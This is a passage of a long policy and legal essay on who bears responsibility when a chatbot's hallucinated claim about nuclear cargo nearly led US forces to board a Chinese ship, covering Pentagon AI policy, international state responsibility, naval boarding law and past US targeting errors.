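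One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it had closed, and much of the early blame fell on them. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice handling because of automation.

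A person who takes the blame for a failure may be at fault even though others contributed to it. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone, and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

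An analyst with a chatbot has more control than the pilots of flight 447 had. The analyst chooses the question, may be able to open the sources, decides whether to issue the report, and usually has more than a few minutes to think. Three Mile Island is a closer comparison, particularly for the commander. The ship report's standard format made it look as if someone had done the analysis, just as the panel made it look as if the valve had closed. Blaming the commander for believing the report would leave the same misleading signal in place for the next commander.

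Elish warns about where blame tends to go, but does not prove that the wrong person has been blamed in any particular case. Nobody is publicly known to have taken the blame for the ship report. The objection would apply if the military punished the analyst without changing the chatbot or the deadlines, or setting a verification standard.

### Refusing to sign

Defenders of the doctrine reply that nobody has to sign what they cannot verify. An analyst who could not find the evidence for the nuclear claim could have held the report back, and a commander who could not learn where the claim came from could have kept the troops off the ship. ODNI's rules give this reply some support. Analysts have the right to reject AI findings, and they can take concerns about analytic standards to an office within their agency. If that fails, or would not keep their complaint confidential, they can go to an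 independent ombuds at ODNI.

The right to refuse helps only if people use it before they suspect anything. A hallucination looks like any other sentence, so an analyst who checks only the claims that seem doubtful will let many false ones through. The reply therefore needs a stricter rule, that an analyst must open the source for every claim someone might act on. It would take experiments to find out how often a careful analyst would catch the error this way, but a reader can learn very little from a signature given without the check.

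Refusal also carries risks. An order to send a report by noon is probably lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it may commit an offence under Article 92, which also punishes neglect. Commanders also have good reasons to want speed. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that faster analysis with AI was letting special forces carry out missions that they could not have carried out years ago (Defense One, 2026). An analyst who delays one of those missions to read the original intercepts may get a poor performance review even if the delay was justified.

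As a third option, the analyst can usually send the report with a plain warning that a chatbot produced the main claim and that nobody has checked it against the sources. This meets the deadline and lets the commander decide whether to wait. A superior could not lawfully order her to describe the claim as verified, because military law forbids false official statements. If she gives the warning and the commander ignores it, most of the blame moves to the commander. She can't fairly say the deadline forced her to mislead the reader if she leaves the warning out.

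Based on public information, the doctrine seems to fit the ship case fairly well. Officials examined the underlying intelligence and found the error when aircraft were reportedly already in the air, so a check was possible. The analyst probably had more time than they did, and may well have been cleared to read the secret intercepts, having been cleared to use a tool that drew on them. An analyst with no access to the originals could at least have said so in the report.

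The reply is much weaker when the tool has summarized thousands of intercepts that no person could read before the deadline. An analyst who refused to sign anything she had not verified would have to stop using the tool, which her superiors introduced so that nobody would need to read all the intercepts. She is still responsible for being honest about what she has checked, but the people who gave her the tool and set the deadline are responsible for the decision to rely on summaries that nobody can check.

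## The view that the leaders who deployed the tool are responsible

An analyst can decide whether to trust a chatbot's answer, but she usually has no say in which chatbot her unit uses, how fast her superiors want reports, or whether there is a rule for checking them. Senior officials make those decisions. If they give an unreliable tool to thousands of people, press them to use it and leave each office to invent its own checks, false reports become more likely in every office, and punishing one analyst does little to prevent the next false report. Much of the evidence for this view comes from the Pentagon's own documents.

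### The AI Acceleration Strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy on 9 January 2026, at most a few months before the near miss with the Chinese ship. The memorandum orders every part of the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

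Much of the memo puts that preference into practice. New commercial models should reach the troops within 30 days of their public release. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's work on AI, must measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and future funding depends mainly on those figures. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute. That could include a Pentagon rule that analysts must check AI output against its sources, although no public evidence shows that the board has waived such a rule.

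The strategy also promotes GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to leading AI models. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth wants it to reach all three million civilian and military personnel, at every level of secrecy. By June 2026 the Pentagon claimed that AI use had risen by 1,775 percent, though *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) put adoption at under 50 percent.

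Nobody has said publicly whether the analyst in the ship case used GenAI.mil. The analyst's chatbot drew on secret intercepts, and according to the White House, it was only in May 2026 that the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on classified networks. The analyst may therefore have been using an older tool.

Staff shortages can also push people towards the platform. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, citing DefenseScoop, reports that Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, told a short-staffed team with a report due to Congress to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". A week later the team called the result its best report in five years. This was not an intelligence report, and the team may have been right about its quality, but a team too short-staffed to write a report probably also lacks the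 people to check it.

Hegseth did ask for truthful models. He ordered the CDAO to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a main criterion for buying AI. But his concern was "ideological" tuning, and a model with no political slant can still falsely report nuclear components in a ship's hold. The memo's public text doesn't mention hallucination or explain how to check an answer. This is consistent with CNN's finding that the military had no single standard for verifying AI output. Hegseth may have inherited that problem, since no earlier Pentagon-wide standard is publicly known.

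### Memorandum 25 and its revocation

President Joe Biden's administration had taken a more cautious approach in National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024. The accompanying White House *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) sorted uses of AI by risk and banned some of them. Agencies had to meet minimum standards for assessing the risks of "high-impact" uses, monitor those systems and follow guidelines on training, according to *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

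One of the bans closely matched the problem in the ship case. It barred agencies from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they clearly warned readers of this. The word "solely" left some room for argument, since an analyst who had added a paragraph of her own could say the ban did not apply. But in the ship case, both the central claim and the formatting came from a chatbot, so the report probably broke the rule if it carried no warning.

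President Trump revoked the memorandum on 5 June 2026, almost certainly after the near miss, which CNN's sources placed in the spring, so the revocation can't explain the error. A ban on unlabelled AI reports apparently existed at the time, which also complicates the case against the leaders. The case then depends on whether anyone had told the analyst about the ban. *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a self-assessment guide from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) for organisations deploying AI, lists the framework among its resources, but an analyst in Hawaii could easily never have opened it.

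Trump's replacement, NSPM-11, rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which removed both the ban and the minimum standards. It also ordered officials to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems by 3 September. They had until 3 October to submit common methods for testing AI and to develop a training curriculum for its users. It is unclear whether they met either deadline. Until a new policy replaces the ban, no presidential rule forbids an unlabelled AI-written report, although ODNI's citation standard still calls for disclosure in the agencies it covers.

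Commentators disagree about how much changed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, titled its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, which contains essays by Nguyen and Horowitz, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz sees more continuity than change. He notes that both presidents wanted humans to remain accountable for AI, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out such a policy. Horowitz seems right about the general principle, but the revocation removed a duty to label AI-written analysis, which is more useful than the principle to a commander reading an intelligence report.

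### Why the directive on autonomous weapons does not apply

The Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon must test them rigorously before fielding them. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the directive as the Pentagon's primary policy on autonomous weapons.

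A chatbot that writes reports doesn't attack anything. People planned the boarding of the Chinese ship, would have carried it out, and called it off. The operation involved plenty of human judgment, but that judgment was based on a false statement about the cargo. The Pentagon's directive normally requires senior officials to approve a drone that chooses and attacks its own targets before it is developed, but it requires no such approval for a chatbot, even if the chatbot's report could lead people to board a ship.

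NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Officials could extend the directive to any software that informs a decision to use force, but it would then cover maps, translation programs and spreadsheets. A separate rule for AI-written reports would probably work better.

### What the auditors found

In November 2024 an evaluation of the CDAO by the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the office's AI policy was overdue. The deputy secretary of defense had ordered a directive setting out the CDAO's role by 1 June 2022. Two years after that deadline, the directive and its accompanying instruction were still drafts, and officials told the inspectors that the delay had caused confusion about the office's responsibilities. The CDAO offered a toolkit for responsible AI, but its use was voluntary. These failures happened under Biden, so leaders who served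 before Hegseth might also share responsibility for weak rules.

The directive now exists, but the office has lost standing. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO from directly below the deputy secretary to a place under the head of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran one of the office's predecessors, said that with the move the Pentagon was telling the force that AI wasn't a priority. Defenders of the move said that it would bring AI from the laboratory to the battlefield faster. Both sides were mostly arguing about the speed of adoption and said little about checking what the systems produce.

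The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined responsible use more directly in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. GAO explains that the CDAO writes the guidance and the armed services and defense agencies carry it out. It found that the CDAO's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) gives the same figure. The authorised posts included one for an AI ethicist. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the remaining posts while the office was being restructured.

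The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises GAO's findings. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The council still has no charter, and in April 2026 the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

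GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. One was Special Operations Command, the parent of the Hawaii headquarters in the ship case. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Bot Mutiny adds that the Marine Corps had no access to responsible-AI tools on classified systems, where an analyst working with intercepts would need them.

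Ten projects cannot represent the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the principles came in a memo, not a binding instruction. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem, but had done neither by 22 October.

Even with seven more staff, the division would not have read the ship report before it went out, because its job is to write guidance, assess systems and help others use AI safely in a department of three million people. Its vacancies are good evidence that leaders gave this work a low priority, but weak evidence of what caused any particular error.

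Programmes to protect civilians should catch mistaken targets whatever the source of the mistake. The inspector general evaluated the Pentagon's programmes in a report of 13 May 2026, which critics in Congress quote page by page in a letter to Hegseth (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026). The Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the eleven objectives in its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm and partly completed the other four, but the inspector general classed all eleven as "at risk" because progress had stopped. Specialist staff had left, and the department no longer had everything it needed to comply fully with the policy that Congress requires it to have.

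Officials from the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the inspectors that cutting these programmes could lead to mistaken targets. Central Command, which later ran the campaign in which the Minab school was hit, had no regulation of its own on civilian harm as of February 2025. No one has shown that the cuts or the missing regulation caused the strike. The Pentagon's policy office replied that it was reviewing the policy to reflect the current leadership's priorities.

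### An error that leaders could foresee

Intelligence officials publicly warned about hallucination about two years before the near miss. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) quotes Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, who compared a generative AI model to a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up. He also said analysts had to be able to identify with "absolute certainty" where information came from. Thousands of analysts were already using Osiris, a CIA chatbot that worked only with unclassified and commercially available information.

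Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defense intelligence officer, thought that agencies would invite disaster if they adopted generative AI too quickly. John Beieler, who led ODNI's work on AI, did not want to deploy a model and discover two or three years later that it did something nobody had expected. His main concern in the interview was private data inside models. Hallucination was a simpler problem for leaders because they already knew about it.

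The leaders also had a better view of the risk than any individual user. Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in 10,000 contains a serious falsehood that the user fails to notice. An analyst who asks ten questions a day for 250 days a year will pass on one of these every four years on average, and may well learn to trust the tool in the meantime. If a million people each ask one question a week, about a hundred of these falsehoods will get through every week. The leaders who gave the tool to a million people should therefore have expected many such errors, even though the analyst can fairly say that hers surprised her.

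Foreseeing an error doesn't prove fault, since any army can foresee that some of its lorries will crash. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. Under his test, failing to take a precaution is negligent when the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. Courts would rarely apply this test to a defence secretary's policy, but it works well enough as a moral guide.

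In the ship case, the burden of checking (B) was perhaps a few hours of a second person's time to examine the intelligence behind the report, and the potential loss (L) included a possible clash with China. Even a small probability of that loss (P) would justify the check. A small P might not justify checking a weekly summary of foreign newspapers that nobody intends to act on. The argument from foreseeability therefore strongly supports a rule requiring checks on reports that could lead to the use of force, but gives much weaker support to keeping chatbots away from analysts.

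Part of the job of deploying a tool is making sure that its users know about its faults. The analyst could have read the same warnings, but a CIA official's remark to a reporter does not count as training.

### The leaders' reply

Hegseth answers that delay also kills people. At SpaceX in January 2026, he called it unacceptable that the Pentagon worked on staffing and committee cycles of months and years, NPR reports. In its text, the White House accuses rivals of using military AI with little regard for human oversight, and argues that AI can protect American troops and make operations precise enough to spare civilians. A warning about a missile attack is useless if an analyst finds it among intercepts an hour too late. Software might also have found the missed note about the school in Minab. Deaths like these are hard to attribute to slow adoption, because inquiries seldom blame the lack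 of a tool.

The leaders can also argue that local commands know their own needs. A special operations headquarters tracking a ship works differently from an office that orders spare parts, and a rule written in Washington might suit neither. Hegseth's strategy favours small, accountable teams over process, and the Pentagon's 2022 plan had already left much of the work on responsible AI to the services and agencies.

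Finally, they can say that standards already exist in ODNI's directives and the law on dereliction of duty. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads NSPM-11 as requiring both speed and safeguards. On that reading, a unit that delivered only speed failed to follow Trump's policy.

Avoiding delay is a good reason to adopt AI, but it doesn't explain why there is no common standard for checking the results. The last-minute check of the ship report can't have taken long. Time also matters less when the Pentagon is writing a standard than during an operation.

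The case for local control is weaker because offices share intelligence reports with each other. The officers planning to board the Chinese ship could know which checks the analyst's office required only if every office followed the same minimum rule or the report described the checks. Commands could still add their own requirements.

The leaders' best defence is that standards already existed. But ODNI's rules may not have covered the analyst's unit, and Hegseth could have made clear whether they did with a one-page order. His strategy requires monthly reports on how fast the main AI projects, including GenAI.mil, are moving, but it does not require a count of the false claims that reach finished reports.

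### Telling a bad policy from a personal lapse

All of this shows that leaders accepted a known risk, but the public evidence can't settle whether their policy caused the error in the ship report. An investigator could start by asking whether another competent analyst with the same training, tool and deadline would probably have done the same thing. Safety specialists call this the substitution test. If several colleagues say they would have sent the report, the problem isn't limited to one person.

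Records from the unit would help more than opinions because they could show what training the analyst had received, whether anyone had told them about the ban on unlabelled AI reports, and how long they had to finish. An email in which a supervisor praised the office with the most chatbot use, or asked why a report was late when "the AI can do it", would be strong evidence against the leaders. So would a warning that the leaders had ignored, perhaps after one of the similar errors that CNN's sources mentioned.

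Dates also help identify the cause of an error. If the unit began using its chatbot in 2025 and nothing about its work changed after January 2026, Hegseth's strategy is a poor explanation, and the missing standard is a better one. If the unit dropped a second review in spring 2026 to meet a speed target, the strategy becomes a much better explanation. A comparison between units would be more convincing. If two headquarters used the same model on similar material, but only one required a colleague to open the sources, and that one passed on far fewer false claims, it would be hard to blame the difference on careless individuals.

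The evidence could also clear the leaders of most of the blame for this report. If the unit clearly required someone to check every AI-generated claim, trained the analyst to follow that rule and allowed enough time for the check, an analyst who skipped it would bear most of the blame for the nuclear claim, even if many posts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI division were empty.

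## What the state owes, and who was punished in earlier cases

If US forces had boarded the ship, China could have made a claim against the United States without showing that any individual American was guilty of anything. It would not have needed to wait for an inquiry into the ship report, which could take months, to divide the blame between the analyst, the commander and the Pentagon's leaders.

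A state can break international law even if each of its officials acted honestly, because most of that law sets duties for states, not for the people who work for them. The United States, for example, has a duty to leave other countries' ships alone on the high seas, and breaks it when its sailors board one without a legal ground. Criminal courts look closely at a person's state of mind because they can send that person to prison, whereas a state can only owe things like money, an apology or a change in its behaviour.

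### Attribution, breach and reparation

Lawyers usually start from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), articles written by a United Nations body of legal experts. Courts and governments treat most of the articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

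Attribution is easy when soldiers are involved. Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ as the state's own, whatever the organ's function or rank. An analyst in Hawaii and a boarding team in the Middle East may never have heard of each other, but the law attributes the actions of both to the United States. Article 7 adds that the state is responsible for what officials do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If the analyst broke the ban then in force on unlabelled AI-written intelligence, that might matter a great deal at a disciplinary hearing in Hawaii, but the United States could not use it as a defence against China. The chatbot does not complicate attribution, because although it is not an organ of any state, the people who used it, issued its answer and acted on it are.

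Breach means the state did something its obligation did not allow. The Commission did not include a general requirement of intent or carelessness, so whether either matters depends on the obligation. In the earlier warehouse example, the state violated the other country's sovereignty as soon as its soldiers crossed the border without that country's consent. This would have been a violation even if the crates had contained drone engines, unless the state had a separate justification such as self-defence.

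Article 31 then requires full reparation for the injury. This can include restitution (restoring the earlier situation as far as possible), compensation for financial loss, and satisfaction (such as an acknowledgement or a formal apology). The state must also stop the wrongful act and, if circumstances require it, offer assurances that it will not happen again. For an error like the one in the ship report, a useful assurance would be a rule that someone must look at the underlying intelligence before a boarding party is sent out because of an AI-written claim.

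Article 23 leaves little room for a government to excuse a hallucination as force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control. The event must make it materially impossible to comply with the obligation, and a false sentence about a ship's cargo does not make it impossible to leave the ship alone. The defence also fails if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. The United States gave its analysts chatbots after its intelligence officials had publicly warned that such tools make things up.

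### Whether an honest mistake excuses the state

Lawyers disagree about how much a sincere but false belief excuses a state. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, addressed the question in January 2020, after Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran and killed 176 people. According to *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), he argues that the law of armed conflict excuses an honest mistake only if it is also reasonable, because an unreasonable mistake means that the attackers failed in their duty to take feasible precautions.

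Two attacks from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia illustrate the difference. A pilot bombed a railway bridge without knowing that a train was about to cross it, and an American crew destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, believing it was a Yugoslav military supply office. Milanovic thinks the embassy mistake was honest but probably not reasonable, since there were plenty of ways to avoid it. The bridge attack is harder to judge, because the pilot fired a second bomb, which also hit the train. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal could not agree on whether the second bomb was reckless.

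Hathaway and Khan observe that Milanovic's test is close to negligence, which is stricter than the recklessness standard that the International Committee of the Red Cross uses for individual guilt. This objection is much less serious when a government has to compensate a family than it would be if the test decided who went to prison.

The dispute is sharper over the decision to use force at all. When the United Nations Security Council debated the American shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible if it had mistakenly believed it was under attack, and several other governments seemed to agree. Scholars remain divided over whether intent matters. An article on Russian drones over Europe in the online journal Just Security lists Milanovic and Russell Buchan among those who think the ban on force is an objective standard,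 under which intent is irrelevant. Christian Henderson considers intent an essential part of a prohibited use of force. Even Milanovic has tentatively suggested an exception for honest and reasonable errors in split-second self-defence.

The case for holding a mistaken state responsible is partly that the state should bear the loss instead of the victims. The passengers on an airliner did nothing to cause the error, while the state that fired had the radar and chose whether to fire. The state also has the evidence, so if it could escape responsibility by showing that its belief was reasonable, victims would often have to contest secret intelligence that they are not allowed to see. The case against is that armed forces have to act under uncertainty, and it seems harsh to say a state broke the law when no competent force would have done better. Article 27 leaves room for a compromise, because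 a state may still have to compensate for the material loss it caused even if the law excuses its act. The article does not settle whether an honest mistake counts as such an excuse.

AI-written reports also raise the question of whose belief has to be reasonable. An officer who received the ship report in the standard format may have had good reason to trust it. The United States as a whole had much less reason, because the same government employed the analyst, supplied the chatbot and held the intercepts that exposed the error. If a tribunal looked only at what the boarding commander knew, a state could make its mistakes more excusable by separating the people who write reports from the people who act on them. That seems a good reason to judge the state on the whole chain, although no international court has yet decided a case about a hallucinated report.

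The mistake in the Minab strike looks honest but unreasonable under Milanovic's test, because the planner's own government had recorded that the building was a school. The United States could therefore be responsible even if the planner was not at fault.

A repeated mistake is also harder to excuse. All states have promised in the Geneva Conventions to "respect and to ensure respect" for them, and Hathaway and Khan argue that this should include correcting systems that keep producing the same errors. They expect this to prevent more deaths than wider criminal liability for individuals would. They set aside responsibility for AI, except to ask in a footnote whether a military has a legal duty to detect and fix the errors of its AI systems. If there were comparable errors before the ship report, as CNN's sources said, the Pentagon would find it harder to call the next one unforeseeable.

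### Boarding the ship under peacetime rules

No one boarded the Chinese ship, so the United States probably owes China nothing. Secretly preparing a boarding and then cancelling it does not breach the rule against boarding. If the team had gone aboard, the legal position would have been very different and would have depended largely on whether peacetime or wartime rules applied.

Article 110 of the Law of the Sea Convention limits when a foreign warship can board a ship on the high seas in peacetime without the consent of the country where the ship is registered (the flag state). There must be reasonable suspicion that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, has no nationality, or secretly has the same nationality as the warship. The convention (United Nations, 1982) extends this rule to exclusive economic zones, the waters where coastal states control fishing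 and drilling. This matters in the Middle East because these zones cover much of the sea there.

Nuclear components are not on the list, so in peacetime, boarding the ship for its cargo would have been unlawful even if the chatbot had been right, unless the flag state consented or a treaty allowed it. The United States has such treaties with several countries that register many foreign-owned ships. Just Security's *Five “Blockades” and One Legal Problem* names Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas, and explains that the agreements allow boardings to seize material related to weapons of mass destruction. China has no such agreement with the United States, but if the Chinese-owned ship was registered in one of those countries, the boarding might have been lawful.

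Article 110 also requires that a boarded ship be compensated for any loss or damage if the suspicion turns out to be unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it. The rule is unusually generous because the owner does not have to prove that the navy was careless. Suppose the chatbot had reported that the ship had no nationality, instead of inventing nuclear components. Boarding the ship to check its papers could have been lawful if the suspicion was reasonable, but the United States would still have had to pay for the delay once the captain produced a genuine registration.

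The United States has not joined the convention, but it accepts most of its rules on navigation as customary law. It joined the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which has a shorter list of grounds for boarding and the same rule on compensation. China did not join that treaty, so customary law would mainly govern a dispute between the two countries.

### Boarding the ship under wartime rules

The ship sailed during a war between the United States and Iran, which gave the US Navy much wider powers. Under the law of naval warfare, a state at war may stop and search merchant ships from neutral countries if it suspects they are carrying contraband. Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues* explains that this body of law takes priority where it conflicts with the ordinary law of the sea. The searching state does not need the flag state's consent, but it must carry out the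 search outside neutral waters.

Contraband means goods that are destined for the enemy and could be useful in war. Components for an Iranian nuclear weapons programme would easily qualify, but the public accounts of the false report describe the parts only as belonging to a nuclear weapons programme and don't give their destination. Without evidence that they were bound for Iran or territory it held, the contraband argument fails.

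The US military claimed these powers openly in April 2026. On 13 April it began a blockade of Iranian ports and warned that it might search neutral ships for contraband. Three days later it claimed a right to search suspected carriers "regardless of location", in a notice that, according to PBS, listed a wide range of goods as contraband. The near miss happened at some point that spring, so it may have come before both notices. If so, the American case could have been weaker, because the San Remo Manual, an influential guide to the law of naval warfare, calls for a state to publish a list of contraband before capturing neutral ships that carry it.

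A ceasefire was also in effect when the blockade began. Just Security says the United States claimed wartime powers over neutral shipping while refraining from air strikes on Iran, and argues that the Pentagon should state its legal basis for each boarding. Later that April, US Navy SEALs boarded an oil tanker, the *Tifani*, in the Bay of Bengal. EJIL: Talk!'s *Beyond the Blockaded Area* points out that tankers in this trade often fly neutral flags and formally count as neutral merchant ships. The *Tifani* was carrying oil away from Iran, so it was hard to describe the cargo as destined for the enemy. The navy would have had a much better argument if there had really been a shipment of nuclear parts to Iran.

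A wartime search still needs reasonable grounds, as Just Security notes of the related power to capture ships that break a blockade. If the false report provided those grounds, the United States could lawfully have searched the ship, found ordinary cargo and let it go. Otherwise, the search was a breach and the United States owed full reparation. The outcome would therefore have depended on whose belief must be reasonable, which is disputed.

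Article 110 gives the owner of a wrongly searched ship automatic compensation in peacetime, but no treaty does so in wartime. The London Declaration of 1909, an attempt to codify the law of naval warfare, would have compensated owners for a capture that a court did not uphold, unless there had been good reasons for the capture, but it never came into force.

Suppose a boarding team holds the ship for three days, at $20,000 a day in lost hire, and breaks $15,000 worth of cargo. In peacetime the United States would owe $75,000, whether it boarded unlawfully because of the cargo or lawfully because of a false suspicion about nationality. In wartime it might owe nothing if the suspicion was reasonable, and the shipowner would bear the loss.

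The larger danger in wartime is that a neutral ship that actively resists a search can become a lawful target. A captain who knew there were no nuclear components aboard might refuse to stop, and the boarding party, believing the report, might take the refusal as confirmation. A false sentence could then lead to a lawful attack on a ship whose crew had been telling the truth. The Maritime Executive calls the ship's voyage commercial, so the ship probably did not have the immunity of a warship or other government vessel.

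China would have had trouble enforcing any claim. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a case would have needed either a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction or the consent of both governments. Otherwise China could have negotiated, or taken countermeasures by suspending some of its obligations towards the United States. The International Law Commission says countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force. In practice, the size of any payment would have depended partly on how much both governments wanted to end the dispute.

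### Four earlier errors

American forces have acted many times on wrong information that did not come from a language model. Four well-known cases give some idea of what happens afterwards.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when it shot down Iran Air flight 655. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving to attack. The ship's recorded data showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, so the crew, under fire, had misread or misreported correct information. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. Victims' families also sued the makers of the ship's weapons system.

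The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 is the closest of the four to the ship report because the error began with an intelligence officer. The CIA had the street address of the supply office it wanted to destroy, and an officer estimated the building's position from the numbering on nearby streets. The databases that should have prevented the strike still listed the embassy at its former address. Another intelligence officer raised doubts about the location before the attack, but the strike went ahead. China and Serbia did not accept that it was an accident.

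On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew was looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. The coordinates led to an empty field, so the crew picked the hospital, a large building nearby that seemed to match the description. The hospital was on a list of places not to attack, but the crew did not have the list. As in Minab, the people choosing the target lacked correct information that someone else in the US military had.

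In Kabul on 29 August 2021, drone operators followed a white car for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing an Islamic State bombing. The driver actually worked for an American aid charity, and the containers they thought held explosives probably held water. The strike killed him and nine others, seven of them children. An air force general later found that confirmation bias had contributed to the error but that nobody had broken the law.

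| Case | The error | Deaths | Payment | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A warship's crew took an airliner for an attacking fighter | 290 | $61.8 million in 1996, for the 248 Iranian victims | Nobody |
| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | The CIA put a military supply office at the embassy's location | 3 | $4.5 million for the bereaved and injured, and $28 million for the building | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others |
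| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | A gunship crew took a hospital for a building held by the Taliban | 42 | $6,000 per death and $3,000 per injury, and $5.7 million towards rebuilding | 16 service members, including a general, but no criminal charges |
| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | Drone operators took an aid worker for a bomber | 10 | Offered in October 2021, amount not public | Nobody |

### Paying without admitting fault

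Governments often compensate people without accepting a legal duty to do so. Lawyers call these ex gratia payments. The four cases broadly support the claim that states pay without admitting fault, if "fault" means legal liability. The United States admitted in every case that it had hit the wrong target, but it avoided accepting that it owed money under international law. In the Iran Air settlement it expressed deep regret and paid without accepting liability. President Bill Clinton apologised to China for the embassy bombing, but his officials described the $4.5 million for the victims as voluntary.

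Kunduz fits the claim less well. US Central Command found that some of those involved had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, which is close to an admission of legal fault. It still concluded that no war crime had occurred, because the errors were unintentional. It treated the money given to families as condolence payments.

The Iran Air settlement averaged about $249,000 for each Iranian victim. At $6,000 per death, payments for all 42 people killed in Kunduz would have totaled $252,000, about the same as for one victim on the airliner, before adjusting for inflation. One likely reason for the difference is bargaining power. Iran had a case before an international court, and China had a permanent seat on the Security Council and a relationship that Washington wanted to repair, while the Afghan families had no comparable leverage.

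Payment could also take a long time. The Iranian families waited more than seven years. Within three months, the United States agreed to pay the Chinese victims, but it took until December to agree on the damage to the building. States can also owe money for failing to prevent harm. In the December agreement, China accepted a duty to pay $2.87 million for damage that protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings in China.

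### Who was disciplined

Nobody was disciplined for Iran Air 655 or the Kabul strike, and the captain of the Vincennes later received a medal for his period in command. But after Kunduz the military disciplined 16 service members, including a general, and after Belgrade the CIA reprimanded managers as well as the people who had worked on the target. The claim that discipline falls on lower ranks or on nobody is therefore only half right. Hathaway and Khan write that no one is generally held responsible in such cases, which is true of criminal guilt, but their own account of Kunduz includes the 16 who were disciplined.

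Punishment rarely reached the people who made policy, and it was usually mild. The punishments after Kunduz ranged from counselling and reprimands to removal from command. The only person publicly reported to have lost a job in the four cases was a middle-ranking CIA officer. No defence secretary or head of an intelligence agency resigned over any of them. The chief constable in Birmingham, by contrast, left his job over false claims that had killed nobody, after politicians questioned him in public.

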